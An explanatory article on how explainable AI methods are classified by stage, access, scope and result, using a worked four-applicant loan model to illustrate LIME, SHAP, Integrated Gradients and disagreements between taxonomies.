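# How explainable AI methods are classified, and why most of them address one user at a time

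## What an explanation method is and how methods can be sorted

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a field of computer science that develops ways to make AI systems understandable to people. Most of its methods deal with machine learning, in which a training procedure derives a system's rules from data instead of a programmer writing them. Banks, hospitals and courts use such systems. An applicant may want to know why a bank turned her down, a doctor may want to check the basis of a diagnosis before acting on it, and a developer may need to locate an error. An explanation method is a procedure that produces an explanation of a model or of one of its outputs. Researchers have published hundreds of these methods, and sorting them requires some idea of what a model is and what counts as explaining it.

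### Trained models and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a computation that takes an input and returns a prediction or a decision. For example, it might take a loan application and return a credit score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mersha, Lam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from an algorithm, which is a set of instructions for carrying out a task. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a collection of past examples. The trained model then applies those numbers to new cases. Because nobody chose the numbers by hand, it is quite possible that nobody knows what they mean.

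An invented loan model makes this concrete. Suppose a bank trains a model with two inputs. Income is 1 if the applicant's income is high and 0 otherwise. Debt is 1 if the applicant's debt is *low* and 0 otherwise, so a 1 counts in the applicant's favour on both inputs. The trained model computes

score = 10 + 30 × income + 10 × debt + 40 × income × debt

and the bank approves an application if the score reaches 50. Only four kinds of applicant exist:

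| Applicant | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0 | 0 | 10 | Refused |
| Low income, low debt | 0 | 1 | 20 | Refused |
| High income, high debt | 1 | 0 | 40 | Refused |
| High income, low debt | 1 | 1 | 90 | Approved |

The product of income and debt in the formula's last term equals 1 only for an applicant with both a high income and low debt, who gets 40 extra points. Low debt therefore adds 10 points for an applicant with a low income (20 against 10) and 50 points for one with a high income (90 against 40), so even in a model this small, no single number describes how much low debt counts.

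Still, anyone who has the formula can follow the model with a pencil. A black-box model is one whose workings a person cannot follow, either because they are secret or because they are too complex. If the bank published only its decisions, even this formula would be a black box to its applicants. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple computing units and may have millions of parameters. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) describes such models as beyond the understanding even of experts. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) summarises remarks by the computer scientist Ed Felten, who lists confidentiality and complexity as separate obstacles. He was right to separate them, because disclosure removes only the secrecy, and an applicant given a million parameters still could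 not follow the model.

Developers accept complex models largely for their accuracy. Speith reports the common view that readable models do not usually predict as well as opaque ones. He also notes that Cynthia Rudin disagrees, holding that readable models could solve most problems satisfactorily given enough time and expertise.

### What counts as an explanation

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour, or of aspects of these, in terms that a human can understand. They use the three nouns for different things. Reasoning is the route from a particular input to a particular output. For example, the applicant with a high income and high debt starts at 10, gains 30 for income, and stops at 40, ten points short. Functioning is the model's internal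 workings, here the bank's formula and its four numbers. Behaviour is what the model does, seen from outside. If the bank reports scores, anyone could compile the table of four scores by submitting four applications, without seeing the formula. An explanation may present one of these or several together.

The same survey provides a notation for this. Let *f* be the trained model, *x* an input, *f(x)* the output for that input and *e* the explanation method. Then *e(f(x))* is a local explanation, which explains a single output, and *e(f)* is a global explanation, which explains the model as a whole. Either can take various forms, such as a list of rules, a small decision tree or a heatmap (an image overlay that colours the regions credited with an output). Some models need no separate method because a person can read the model itself as its explanation, and for these Nauta and colleagues write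 *e = f*. The bank's formula is an example, provided the person is allowed to see it.

In every other case, *e* and *f* are different things, so *e* can misdescribe *f*. For example, a bank could give a plausible reason for a refusal that had nothing to do with how the score was calculated.

The notation also includes the model and the input but not the recipient, the person or body the explanation is for. The definition requires terms that a human can understand but doesn't specify which human. A credit analyst might accept the loan formula as a full explanation, while an applicant who has forgotten her algebra might not. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, call the recipient the "explainee" and allow that it need not be human, since software agents may also exchange explanations.

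The literature uses "interpretability" as often as "explainability", and researchers disagree on whether the words differ. Nauta and colleagues equate them, partly to avoid excluding research that uses the other word. Mersha and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model works and "explainability" for why it made a particular prediction. Schwalbe and Finzel also distinguish the two, but they count a model as interpretable only if a person can also understand its purpose. The standards body ISO (2025) put both words in the title of its technical specification on the subject. The disagreement matters little for sorting methods, since surveys on both sides use much the same categories.

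### From expert systems to deep learning

The demand for explanations is older than deep learning. Schwalbe and Finzel trace it to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed AI systems that would reason in a formal language that people could read and correct. The expert systems of the late 1970s and 1980s came close to this idea by using if-then rules that programmers had written with human specialists. Mycin, for example, which diagnosed infections and suggested antibiotics, could answer a "why" question by translating its rules into English. Doctors wanted such explanations. Mueller and colleagues cite a ranking of fifteen desirable abilities for medical diagnostic systems in which explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

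The translated rules were still poor explanations. According to one Mycin rule, an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. Mycin could display the rule, but the program contained no information about why living there should matter. From the mid-1980s, researchers tried to fit explanations to the user's goals and existing knowledge, with some success in tutoring software. Expert systems then lost favour, and Mueller and colleagues call the roughly two decades that followed an "Explainability Winter".

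The field's name dates from that lull. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) described a training game for the US Army in which the player commands about 120 computer-controlled soldiers. After a mission, the player could replay it, click on a soldier and choose questions about the platoon from a menu, such as what its task was or how much ammunition it had left. The program answered by filling in sentence templates from a log of the mission. It could not explain why a platoon should secure the perimeter before assaulting a building, because its task descriptions held the order of the steps but not the reasons for it. Mycin had much the same gap. Van Lent and colleagues wrote that Explainable AI should ideally give "the user" an easily understood chain of reasoning from an order to the resulting behaviour.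 This early description, which Nauta and colleagues drew on for their own definition, already referred to a single user.

Deep learning revived the subject in the 2010s and made it harder. An expert system's rules came from what specialists had said, so turning them back into words was often straightforward, but a neural network's parameters don't start out as words. As researchers looked for other ways to explain these networks, the number of XAI publications rose past several hundred a year, by Speith's account, and overviews that sort the methods became popular as a way of keeping up.

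### Stage, access and scope

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that proposed or used a classification of explanation methods. The only distinctions common to all of them were when the explanation arises, which models the method can handle, and how much of the model the explanation covers. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a unifying framework, still lists these distinctions as the usual way of organising explanation methods. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses them and adds two more: what a method returns and how it computes the result.

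Methods can be sorted by stage, meaning when explainability is introduced. An ante hoc approach, also called "intrinsic" or "explainable by design", builds explainability into the model from the start, so that people can read the model itself. The standard example is a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. A post hoc method extracts an explanation from a model after training, and that model is usually opaque. The best-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which feeds the trained model many altered versions of one input and fits a much simpler model to the outputs.

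Size limits what ante hoc design can achieve. Nobody can take in a decision tree with thousands of branches, even though it consists only of simple questions. Speith points out that such a model may itself need post hoc explanation, and *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool for decision trees that are often too large to understand directly.

Methods can also be sorted by the access they need to the model. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model. Submitting four test applications to the bank and writing down the scores would be a primitive version. Testing every kind of applicant would be impractical, since just thirty yes-or-no inputs make over a billion combinations, so practical methods such as LIME use a sample. A model-specific method uses the internals of a certain kind of model. For instance, a basic saliency map shows how strongly each pixel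 of an image affects a neural network's output. Computing it requires gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. An outsider who examines a company's secret model will often have to use model-agnostic methods.

Explanations can be sorted by scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the bank refused a particular application, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behavior, such as what the bank rewards. LIME gives local explanations. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the partial dependence plot as an example of a global explanation. This plot shows how a model's average output changes as one input changes. If half of the bank's applicants at every income level have low debt, the plot for income would show an average score of 15 for low incomes and 65 for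 high ones.

That is a correct summary of the model, but it would mislead the applicant with a high income and high debt. The average of 65 is well above the threshold of 50, yet her score is 40 and the bank refuses her. It is just as easy to make the opposite error. Someone who learns that she was refused because of her debt might conclude that low debt is enough for approval, when the bank also refuses applicants with low debt and a low income. Mueller and colleagues make the general point that an explanation of one decision does not give the same information as an explanation of how the system works.

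Scope can apply to readable models too. Speith observes that a person may be able to trace one case down the branches of a huge decision tree without being able to survey the whole tree, which makes the tree explainable locally but hardly globally.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), on the computer analysis of tissue images, treats stage, access and scope as independent axes, whereas Speith applies the access distinction only to post hoc methods. LIME is post hoc, model-agnostic and local. A partial dependence plot is also post hoc and model-agnostic, but it is global. A saliency map is post hoc and local but model-specific. In computational pathology, most methods are post hoc, model-specific and local.

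## How taxonomies are built and where they disagree

Classifying methods by stage, access and scope leaves out a good deal. LIME and a search for the smallest change that would have got a loan application approved are both post hoc, model-agnostic and local. But LIME returns a weight for each input, while the search returns an altered application. Distinguishing them requires further categories, which researchers have chosen in quite different ways. Of the eleven papers Speith compared, one sorts methods mainly by how they function, one by the result they produce, five by a set of separate conceptual dimensions, and four by a mixture.

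### Four ways of building a taxonomy

Speith uses "functioning" to mean the way a method gets information out of a model. His example is a 2019 taxonomy by Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller. Its perturbation category covers methods that alter the input and record what happens to the output. For example, changing "high debt" to "low debt" on a loan application might raise the score from 40 to 90. Another category, leveraging structure, covers methods that use the model's construction, for instance by computing a neural network's gradients. Meta-explanation covers methods that aggregate the explanations that other methods produce. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) added categories for architecture modification, which simplifies the network itself, and the extraction of examples. Speith recommends this kind of taxonomy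 to people who want to develop new methods, because it gives them a quick idea of which techniques already exist.

Someone choosing a method for a product probably cares more about its result than about how it works. A 2021 taxonomy by McDermid and colleagues distinguishes three kinds of result: importance scores for the input features, surrogate models (simple models that imitate a complex one) and examples. Speith thinks people without much background in machine learning can grasp scores and examples quickly, whereas surrogate models suit readers who know how to probe them. He also points out that a method's functioning doesn't determine its result. Perturbation can produce importance scores or a surrogate, and a surrogate can also come from a network's internals, so a classification that records only functioning or only results loses information.

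The conceptual approach classifies every method separately along each dimension. The core dimensions are stage, access and scope, and an author can add more without changing the existing ones. Vilone and Longo, for example, added output format in 2021, which can be numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed. Speith recommends this approach to readers who want an overview of the whole field. Its weakness is that the core dimensions are technical, so a psychologist who wants to know which explanations suit human thinking learns little from knowing that a method is model-agnostic.

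The mixed approach arranges everything in one tree, with stage and access at the upper levels and four main categories at the lowest: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues drew such a tree, as did three other groups in the comparison. Speith considers the mixed approach best for newcomers, partly because these papers present so many methods. He also warns readers to treat the trees with caution, which is in tension with his recommendation because newcomers are the least likely to notice the trees' flaws.

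### Four explanation problems

The influential earlier paper *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) classifies methods by the problem they are meant to solve. It first separates reverse engineering, which explains an existing black box, from designing a model that needs no such explanation. It then divides reverse engineering into three problems, for four in all, and defines each by its input and required output. In the table, *f* is again the model and *e* the explanation method, and *D* is a dataset.

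| Problem | What the method has to produce | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | *e(f, D) = g*, a readable model that imitates *f* as a whole | The rule "approve if income is high" |
| Outcome explanation | *e(f, D) = g*, a readable model from which a person can derive the reasons for one output *f(x)* | "Refused because, at this income, high debt keeps the score below 50" |
| Inspection | *e(f, D) = v*, a representation, usually visual, of how *f* behaves | A plot of the average score against income |
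| Transparent design | A training procedure that turns *D* directly into a readable model, without any *f* | A small decision tree that the bank trains on its past loans |

The first row also shows how to check such an explanation. The rule "approve if income is high" matches the decision of the bank's model for three of the four kinds of applicant, but not for those with high income and high debt. If all four kinds are equally common, the rule agrees with the model 75% of the time. Guidotti and colleagues call this agreement fidelity and distinguish it from accuracy, which compares predictions with actual outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. A rule could predict repayment better than the bank's model does and yet explain that model poorly.

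Guidotti and colleagues define their categories clearly but don't apply them consistently in the survey. Outcome explanation requires a readable model that imitates the black box. Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps for image-recognition networks, creates no such model, yet they list it there with LIME. They list Integrated Gradients, which divides the credit for one output among the inputs, under inspection, alongside plots of a model's general behaviour. By scope it belongs with Grad-CAM. The problem seems to be the formal definition of inspection, which requires a visual representation but doesn't specify whether it covers one output or all of them.

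The survey also raises two questions about access: whether the person seeking an explanation can query the model at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and whether she knows all the features the model uses. It leaves both aside because its authors found too little literature on them. Both matter in practice. For example, an applicant with one refusal letter can't run a method that needs thousands of queries, even if the method is model-agnostic.

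*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) restates the three reverse-engineering problems but regroups the methods by data type. This makes sense for practitioners, who usually start out knowing whether they have tables, images or text.

### Longer lists and wider targets

Adding dimensions to a taxonomy is easy. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) lists 36 properties in five groups: functional requirements, operational requirements, usability, safety and validation. Sokol and Flach want every explanation method to come with a sheet that records these properties.

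Some of their entries refine the familiar distinctions. They add a level between local and global called the cohort, which is a subgroup of the data or a region of the model's decision space. In the loan model, for example, the decision for high-income applicants depends on debt alone, and low debt is always worth 50 points. This is true of everyone in that cohort but not of the model as a whole, so the explanation is neither local nor global. They also add a category between model-agnostic and model-specific for methods that work on one family of models, such as linear ones.

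Other entries, such as information leakage, have no place in the usual trees. Showing an applicant exactly which change would have secured approval may also reveal a threshold that the bank wants to keep secret. Sokol and Flach suggest making such explanations less precise, for example by saying "slightly more" instead of giving a figure. They also want each sheet to state whether it describes a method in theory or a particular piece of software, because the software can lack properties that the method has in theory. For example, counterfactual explanations could in principle be part of a dialogue in which the user asks about the changes that interest her, but many implementations only print a single counterfactual.

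Speith objects that so many dimensions obscure the overview, but he concedes that Sokol and Flach were compiling attributes and not directly proposing a taxonomy. That concession mostly answers his objection, because a long checklist can help someone about to deploy one method, even if it can't help someone trying to make sense of hundreds. The properties are also not independent. Sokol and Flach note that a model-agnostic method has to be post hoc, so some combinations never occur.

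Sokol and Flach's list also distinguishes three things one might explain: the data, the model and its predictions. Most of the field deals with predictions. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier surveys for this focus and propose a taxonomy with six components: data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality and the channel of communication. A loan applicant might reasonably ask which past loans the bank used for training, or how often the model is wrong about people like her, and she could not learn either from feature scores. However, the taxonomy widens the field considerably by including documentation and quality reports, which many researchers would not count as explanation methods.

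Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys, merged their terms into one taxonomy and illustrated it with more than 50 methods. Paterakis and colleagues describe its three main parts as the problem definition, the "explanator" (the component that produces the explanation) and the metrics for evaluating it. Schwalbe and Finzel complain that many taxonomies are shallow or serve only to organize chapters, and that each of the detailed ones contains aspects missing from the others. They call their own complete with respect to what the literature had already considered. A merged vocabulary helps readers translate between surveys, but it doesn't resolve where a method belongs when the surveys disagree about the method itself.

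### One method under several labels

Taxonomies of explainable AI methods often disagree. LIME appears in Speith's comparison as a surrogate model, as explanation by simplification and as a feature importance method. The first two labels mean the same thing, although a newcomer would be unlikely to guess this because "simplification" sounds as if the original model had been simplified. The third label is also correct, because LIME fits a simple model near one input and then reports that model's weights as importance scores. Its label therefore depends on whether a taxonomy treats the simple model or the scores as the result.

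Taxonomies classify counterfactual explanations less consistently. These explanations state which change to the input would have changed the output, such as "with low debt, the bank would have approved the loan". Belle and Papantonis classify them as local explanations, though they discuss them in their section on simplification. McDermid and colleagues classify them as examples, presumably because the user can examine the altered application as a case. The two labels are compatible, because "local" describes how much of the model the explanation covers and "example" describes what the user receives.

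TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how strongly a concept chosen by a person, such as stripes, affects a network's tendency to recognise a class, such as zebras. Angelov and colleagues put it under concept models, Samek and Müller under meta-explanation. Speith observes that the classifications of both TCAV and counterfactuals differ completely between taxonomies.

Taxonomies also disagree about Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, another method that scores input features. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based, while Samek and Müller put Integrated Gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under leveraging structure. Both classifications are defensible, because each method uses both altered inputs and the network's internals, but each taxonomy allows only one category per method. Both methods compare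 the actual input with a reference input, such as an entirely black image. Integrated Gradients moves from the reference to the actual input in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the two inputs' results backwards through the network's layers, which combines a change of input with knowledge of the structure.

### What is wrong with the mixed tree

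The mixed tree has this problem throughout its lowest level, where the categories answer three different questions. "Visual" describes the format in which a person sees an explanation, "local" describes how much of the model it covers, and "simplification" and "feature relevance" describe what the method produces. Listing them side by side implies that each method belongs under only one, but a method can be visual, local and based on feature relevance at once.

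LIME belongs in all four categories because it builds a simplified model, reads feature scores from it, explains a single output, and can display the scores as a bar chart or as highlighted regions of an image. Angelov and colleagues, and Belle and Papantonis, make a second error by listing visual and local explanations only under model-agnostic methods. Speith finds no basis for this restriction, and a basic saliency map is a counterexample. It is a visual explanation of a single output, but it is model-specific because it requires a network's gradients. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid this error by allowing visual and local explanations under model-specific methods too, but they keep the four overlapping categories.

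A survey needs chapters, and overlapping chapters do little harm as long as the authors tell readers about the overlap. Speith writes that Minh and colleagues say some methods fit several categories, but that the other mixed taxonomies often include no such note. Readers of those taxonomies might treat "visual methods" and "local methods" as separate groups and conclude that one is more common than the other, when many methods belong to both.

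Speith fixes this by giving each question its own dimension. He keeps stage, access and scope, adds functioning, result and output format, and leaves room for others, such as the type of problem and the type of input data. He also lets a method take more than one value on a dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a feature relevance method, and nobody has to decide whether Integrated Gradients works by gradients or by perturbation.

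### Ten methods classified

The following table applies these six dimensions to ten methods, two of which have not yet been introduced. Trepan, published in 1996, queries a neural network and grows a decision tree that imitates it. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the input features. The output formats listed for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and TCAV come from Vilone and Longo, as Speith reports them.

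| Method | Stage | Access | Scope | Functioning | Result | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Ante hoc | Not applicable | Local and global | Not applicable | The model itself | Rules or diagram |
| Trepan | Post hoc | Model-agnostic | Global | Perturbation | Surrogate model | Rules or diagram |
| Partial dependence plot | Post hoc | Model-agnostic | Global | Perturbation | Feature relevance | Visual |
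| LIME | Post hoc | Model-agnostic | Local | Perturbation | Surrogate model and feature relevance | Mixed |
| SHAP | Post hoc | Model-agnostic in its general version | Local | Perturbation | Feature relevance | Numerical |
| Integrated Gradients | Post hoc | Model-specific | Local | Structure and perturbation | Feature relevance | Visual |
| DeepLIFT | Post hoc | Model-specific | Local | Structure and perturbation | Feature relevance | Visual |
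| Grad-CAM | Post hoc | Model-specific | Local | Structure | Feature relevance | Visual |
| TCAV | Post hoc | Model-specific | Global | Structure | Relevance of concepts | Numerical |
| Counterfactual explanation | Post hoc | Usually model-agnostic | Local | Perturbation | Example or feature relevance | Text or numbers |

Trepan's entry under access reflects that it only submits inputs and reads outputs. Its inventors built it for neural networks, but Guidotti and colleagues point out that such a method could imitate any black box, whatever its original purpose.

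The output format column is the least reliable. Vilone and Longo call SHAP numerical and Integrated Gradients visual, but both compute one number for each feature. Software can overlay the numbers on the image if the features are pixels, or print them if the features are income and debt, so the format often depends more on the data and the display than on the method.

The result column has a different weakness, which is that three categories are too few. Speith files both counterfactuals and TCAV under feature relevance. To do so, he has to stretch "feature" to include TCAV's user-defined concepts, which are not among the model's inputs, and stretch "relevance" to include counterfactuals, since the statement about low debt shows that debt mattered without giving it a score. He suggests subcategories for different kinds of feature. He also proposes adding fidelity as a dimension, arguing that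 many post hoc explanations do not represent what goes on in the model. Fidelity would be a valuable addition, but it is a matter of degree and may vary from model to model, so nobody could fill in the column from a description of the method alone.

### Two taxonomies from 2026

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* combines stage, access and scope with five families of methods: backpropagation-based, perturbation-based, feature-based, concept-based and example-based. Keeping the families separate from the three axes avoids the worst fault of the mixed tree. The list of families still has a milder version of that fault, because the first two describe how a method works and the other three describe the terms in which it explains. The review puts LIME in the perturbation family and SHAP in the feature family, although both perturb inputs and return feature scores.

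Attention is harder to classify. Many pathology models divide a slide into thousands of small patches and compute a weight for each, which determines how much the patch contributes to the final output. Researchers display these weights as a heatmap. The review groups them with the backpropagation methods but states that this is for convenience, since the model computes the weights while making its prediction and no backpropagation is involved. On the stage axis, it counts them as ante hoc. Yet the weights show only one step of the computation, so a person who reads them still can't follow the rest of the network, as they could with a true ante hoc method, where the whole model serves as its own explanation.

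Scope is also defined inconsistently. The review lists "regional/slide" as a value between local and global, but its definition of local already includes a single slide. The difference matters because a pathologist may learn little about the diagnosis for a whole slide from an explanation of one patch. "A single output" is ambiguous when a model produces outputs at several levels.

The other taxonomy is much narrower. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider only methods that split one output into contributions from the input features. Such a method gives each feature *i* a number *φᵢ* and aims to satisfy

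φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

where *d* is the number of features, *x* is the actual input and *x′* is a reference input. In the table above, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all have the same stage, scope and result. Sarpong and Commey want to explain why methods so alike still disagree. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

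They answer that the methods differ in five mathematical choices. These are the value function (what it means for a feature to be absent), the reference (what the input is compared with), the path from reference to input, the perturbation distribution (which altered inputs count as nearby) and the conservation rule (what quantity the method passes back through the network).

The loan model shows how much the reference matters. The approved applicant scores 90. Let income and debt vary continuously between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for high income and low debt. If the reference is the applicant with low income and high debt, who scores 10, Integrated Gradients moves both inputs from 0 to 1 together. At a fraction α of the way, the gradient is 30 + 40α for income and 10 + 40α for debt. These average 50 and 30, which add up to the 80-point difference in scores. If the reference is instead the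 applicant with high income and high debt, who scores 40, only debt changes, so debt gets all 50 points of the difference and income gets 0. Both calculations are correct, but income is the main reason for the approval in the first and not a reason in the second.

This also resolves the disagreement over Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Gradients by its reference and path, and DeepLIFT by its reference and conservation rule. They report that one version of DeepLIFT converges to Integrated Gradients when the steps in the input become small. Putting the two methods in opposite categories hides how closely related they are. The taxonomy's precision limits its coverage, however. It leaves out counterfactuals, examples, concept-bottleneck models and research on the internal mechanisms of networks.

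### Where methods for language models fit

Language models are harder to fit into the older categories than pathology is. An input feature is usually something like income or a pixel, but a language model's input is a string of words, and its users often want to know about a fact or a plan that no single word contains. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computation inside a network. Guidotti and colleagues included a modest forerunner of it in their 2018 survey, where they listed "neurons activation", the study of which units in a network respond to which inputs, as one kind of explanation.

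One of its tools is the sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, numbers called activations pass from layer to layer, and a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers train a second network, the autoencoder, to express these activations as a combination of a few active elements, called features, from a very large set. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a particular city or errors in computer code. Researchers often name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

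A sparse autoencoder is easy to classify by stage and access. It is post hoc, because the language model already exists, and model-specific, because it needs the model's activations. Its scope depends on how it is used. The full set of features describes the model in general, while the few that are active on one prompt help explain one output. The method doesn't fit the result column well. It reconstructs activations and doesn't imitate the model's decisions, so it isn't a surrogate in the usual sense, and its features aren't inputs that could be assigned credit. It is closest to TCAV, but a person chooses TCAV's concepts beforehand and has to interpret the autoencoder's features afterwards. Speith's subcategories for kinds of feature would need to include both TCAV's concepts and the autoencoder's features.

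A circuit is a set of components inside a network, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the correct name. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch components off or replace their activations and see whether the behaviour changes. This method is again post hoc and model-specific. It is also a form of perturbation, but it changes the model's interior, while Speith's category refers to changes in the input. A circuit may account for one prompt or for a class of similar prompts, and in the second case Sokol and Flach's label "cohort" fits better than "local" or "global". They also divide explanations into associations, contrasts and causal mechanisms. Feature scores are associations, while a circuit is a proposed mechanism.

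The model's own written reasoning is the hardest explanation to classify. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and a user can also ask for a justification afterwards. The format is text and the scope is one answer, but access is less clear. The usual distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods combines two questions, what a method needs to see and which models it can handle. Both answers point to the same category for LIME and for saliency maps, but they conflict for written reasoning. Reading the text requires no view of the internals, which suggests a model-agnostic method, yet the procedure works only with models that write.

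Mislabeling an explanation's stage, as ante hoc or post hoc, would do real damage. A justification that the model writes after its answer is post hoc, even though no separate program produces it. Reasoning written before the answer looks ante hoc, because the model generates the answer with that text already in place, and the answer may depend on it. But the text, like attention weights, is not the model, and much of the computation takes place in activations that the text need not describe. Sokol and Flach exempt ante hoc explanations from any test of soundness (how truthful an explanation is to the model) because the same algorithm produces the explanation and the prediction. This is reasonable for a small decision tree, but applying it to written reasoning would exempt the kind of explanation that most needs the test, since fluent text can be plausible without being faithful.

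*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* raises a related worry about vision-language models, which handle images and text together. The review notes that their written rationales mostly describe what is in an image and do not identify which parts of it drive a particular prediction, such as a patient's survival. For example, a rationale may correctly say that a slide shows dense tumour tissue even if that tissue had no bearing on the prediction.

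Text can also come from a different model. Paterakis and colleagues propose an agent built on a language model that collects the outputs of several explanation methods and rewrites them for users with different levels of expertise. The user would again see prose, but it would be a secondhand post hoc account. If it gave the wrong reason for a refused loan, the error could be in the feature scores or in the rewriting, and the label "textual" would not indicate which.

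## How local post hoc methods explain a single output

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all explain one output of a trained model by running the model on altered inputs. They differ in which alterations they try and what they compute from the results. The bank's loan model accepts only four inputs, so anyone can carry out each method by hand and compare the explanation with the model's outputs for all four. Most examples below concern the approved applicant, who has a high income and low debt and scores 90.

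### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which relies on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. LIME first divides the input into parts a person would recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. It then makes thousands of altered inputs by deleting random selections of parts (deleted patches are turned grey) and records the model's output for each one. Finally, it fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original. The linear model adds up one number per part, and those numbers are the explanation.

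Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where *f* is the black-box model, *x* is the original input and the sum runs over the altered inputs *z*. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the two inputs and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω is a penalty for complexity. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues simply capped the number of parts that *g* could use, at ten for images.

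For the loan applicant, deleting a part can mean replacing a favourable value with the unfavourable one. Suppose each replacement halves the weight, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.2 if D² is the number of changed features. The best-fitting linear model is then

score ≈ −7.8 + 56.7 × income + 36.7 × debt

so LIME reports 56.7 for income and 36.7 for low debt. The next table compares its scores with the bank's.

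| Altered input | Weight | Bank's score | LIME's fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 | 90 | 85.6 |
| Debt changed to high | 0.5 | 40 | 48.9 |
| Income changed to low | 0.5 | 20 | 28.9 |
| Both changed | 0.25 | 10 | −7.8 |

The fitted model gets all four decisions right, but it is off by 4.4 points on the score of the applicant whose decision it is meant to explain. The error arises because a linear formula has no term for the 40-point bonus that goes only to applicants with both features, so the fit has to spread the bonus over income and debt. If the cap allowed only one feature, LIME would keep income and drop debt, and the applicant would not learn from the explanation that the bank would have refused her with high debt.

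LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. For one post, LIME's explanation gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same headers, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

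Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits. First, the chosen parts may be unable to express what the model responds to. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches explains why, because the tone covers the whole image. Second, if the model is far from linear even close to the input, no faithful linear explanation may exist. They suggest measuring how well *g* fits and showing the user the result. In the loan example, this would mean showing the errors in the table along with the two weights.

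### SHAP

LIME's weighting is a matter of judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wanted to replace it with one that follows from stated principles. They took these from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each player the average of what she adds to the group's earnings over all the orders in which the players could join. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as players and the model's output as the earnings.

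Let the reference be the applicant with neither favourable feature, who scores 10. If income joins first, it raises the score from 10 to 40 and contributes 30. If it joins after low debt, it raises the score from 20 to 90 and contributes 70. The average is 50. Low debt contributes 10 if it joins first and 50 if it joins second, for an average of 30. The two values sum to 80, exactly the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. For any number of features, the formula is

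φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *F* is the set of all features, the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which precisely the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee require three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. For example, if the bank doubled its 40-point bonus, the attribution for low debt could not fall (it would rise from 30 to 50). Building on a 1985 proof by the economist H. Peyton Young, Lundberg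 and Lee showed that among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual weights lacks at least one of them. In the loan example it lacks local accuracy, because its total is 85.6 and the model's output is 90.

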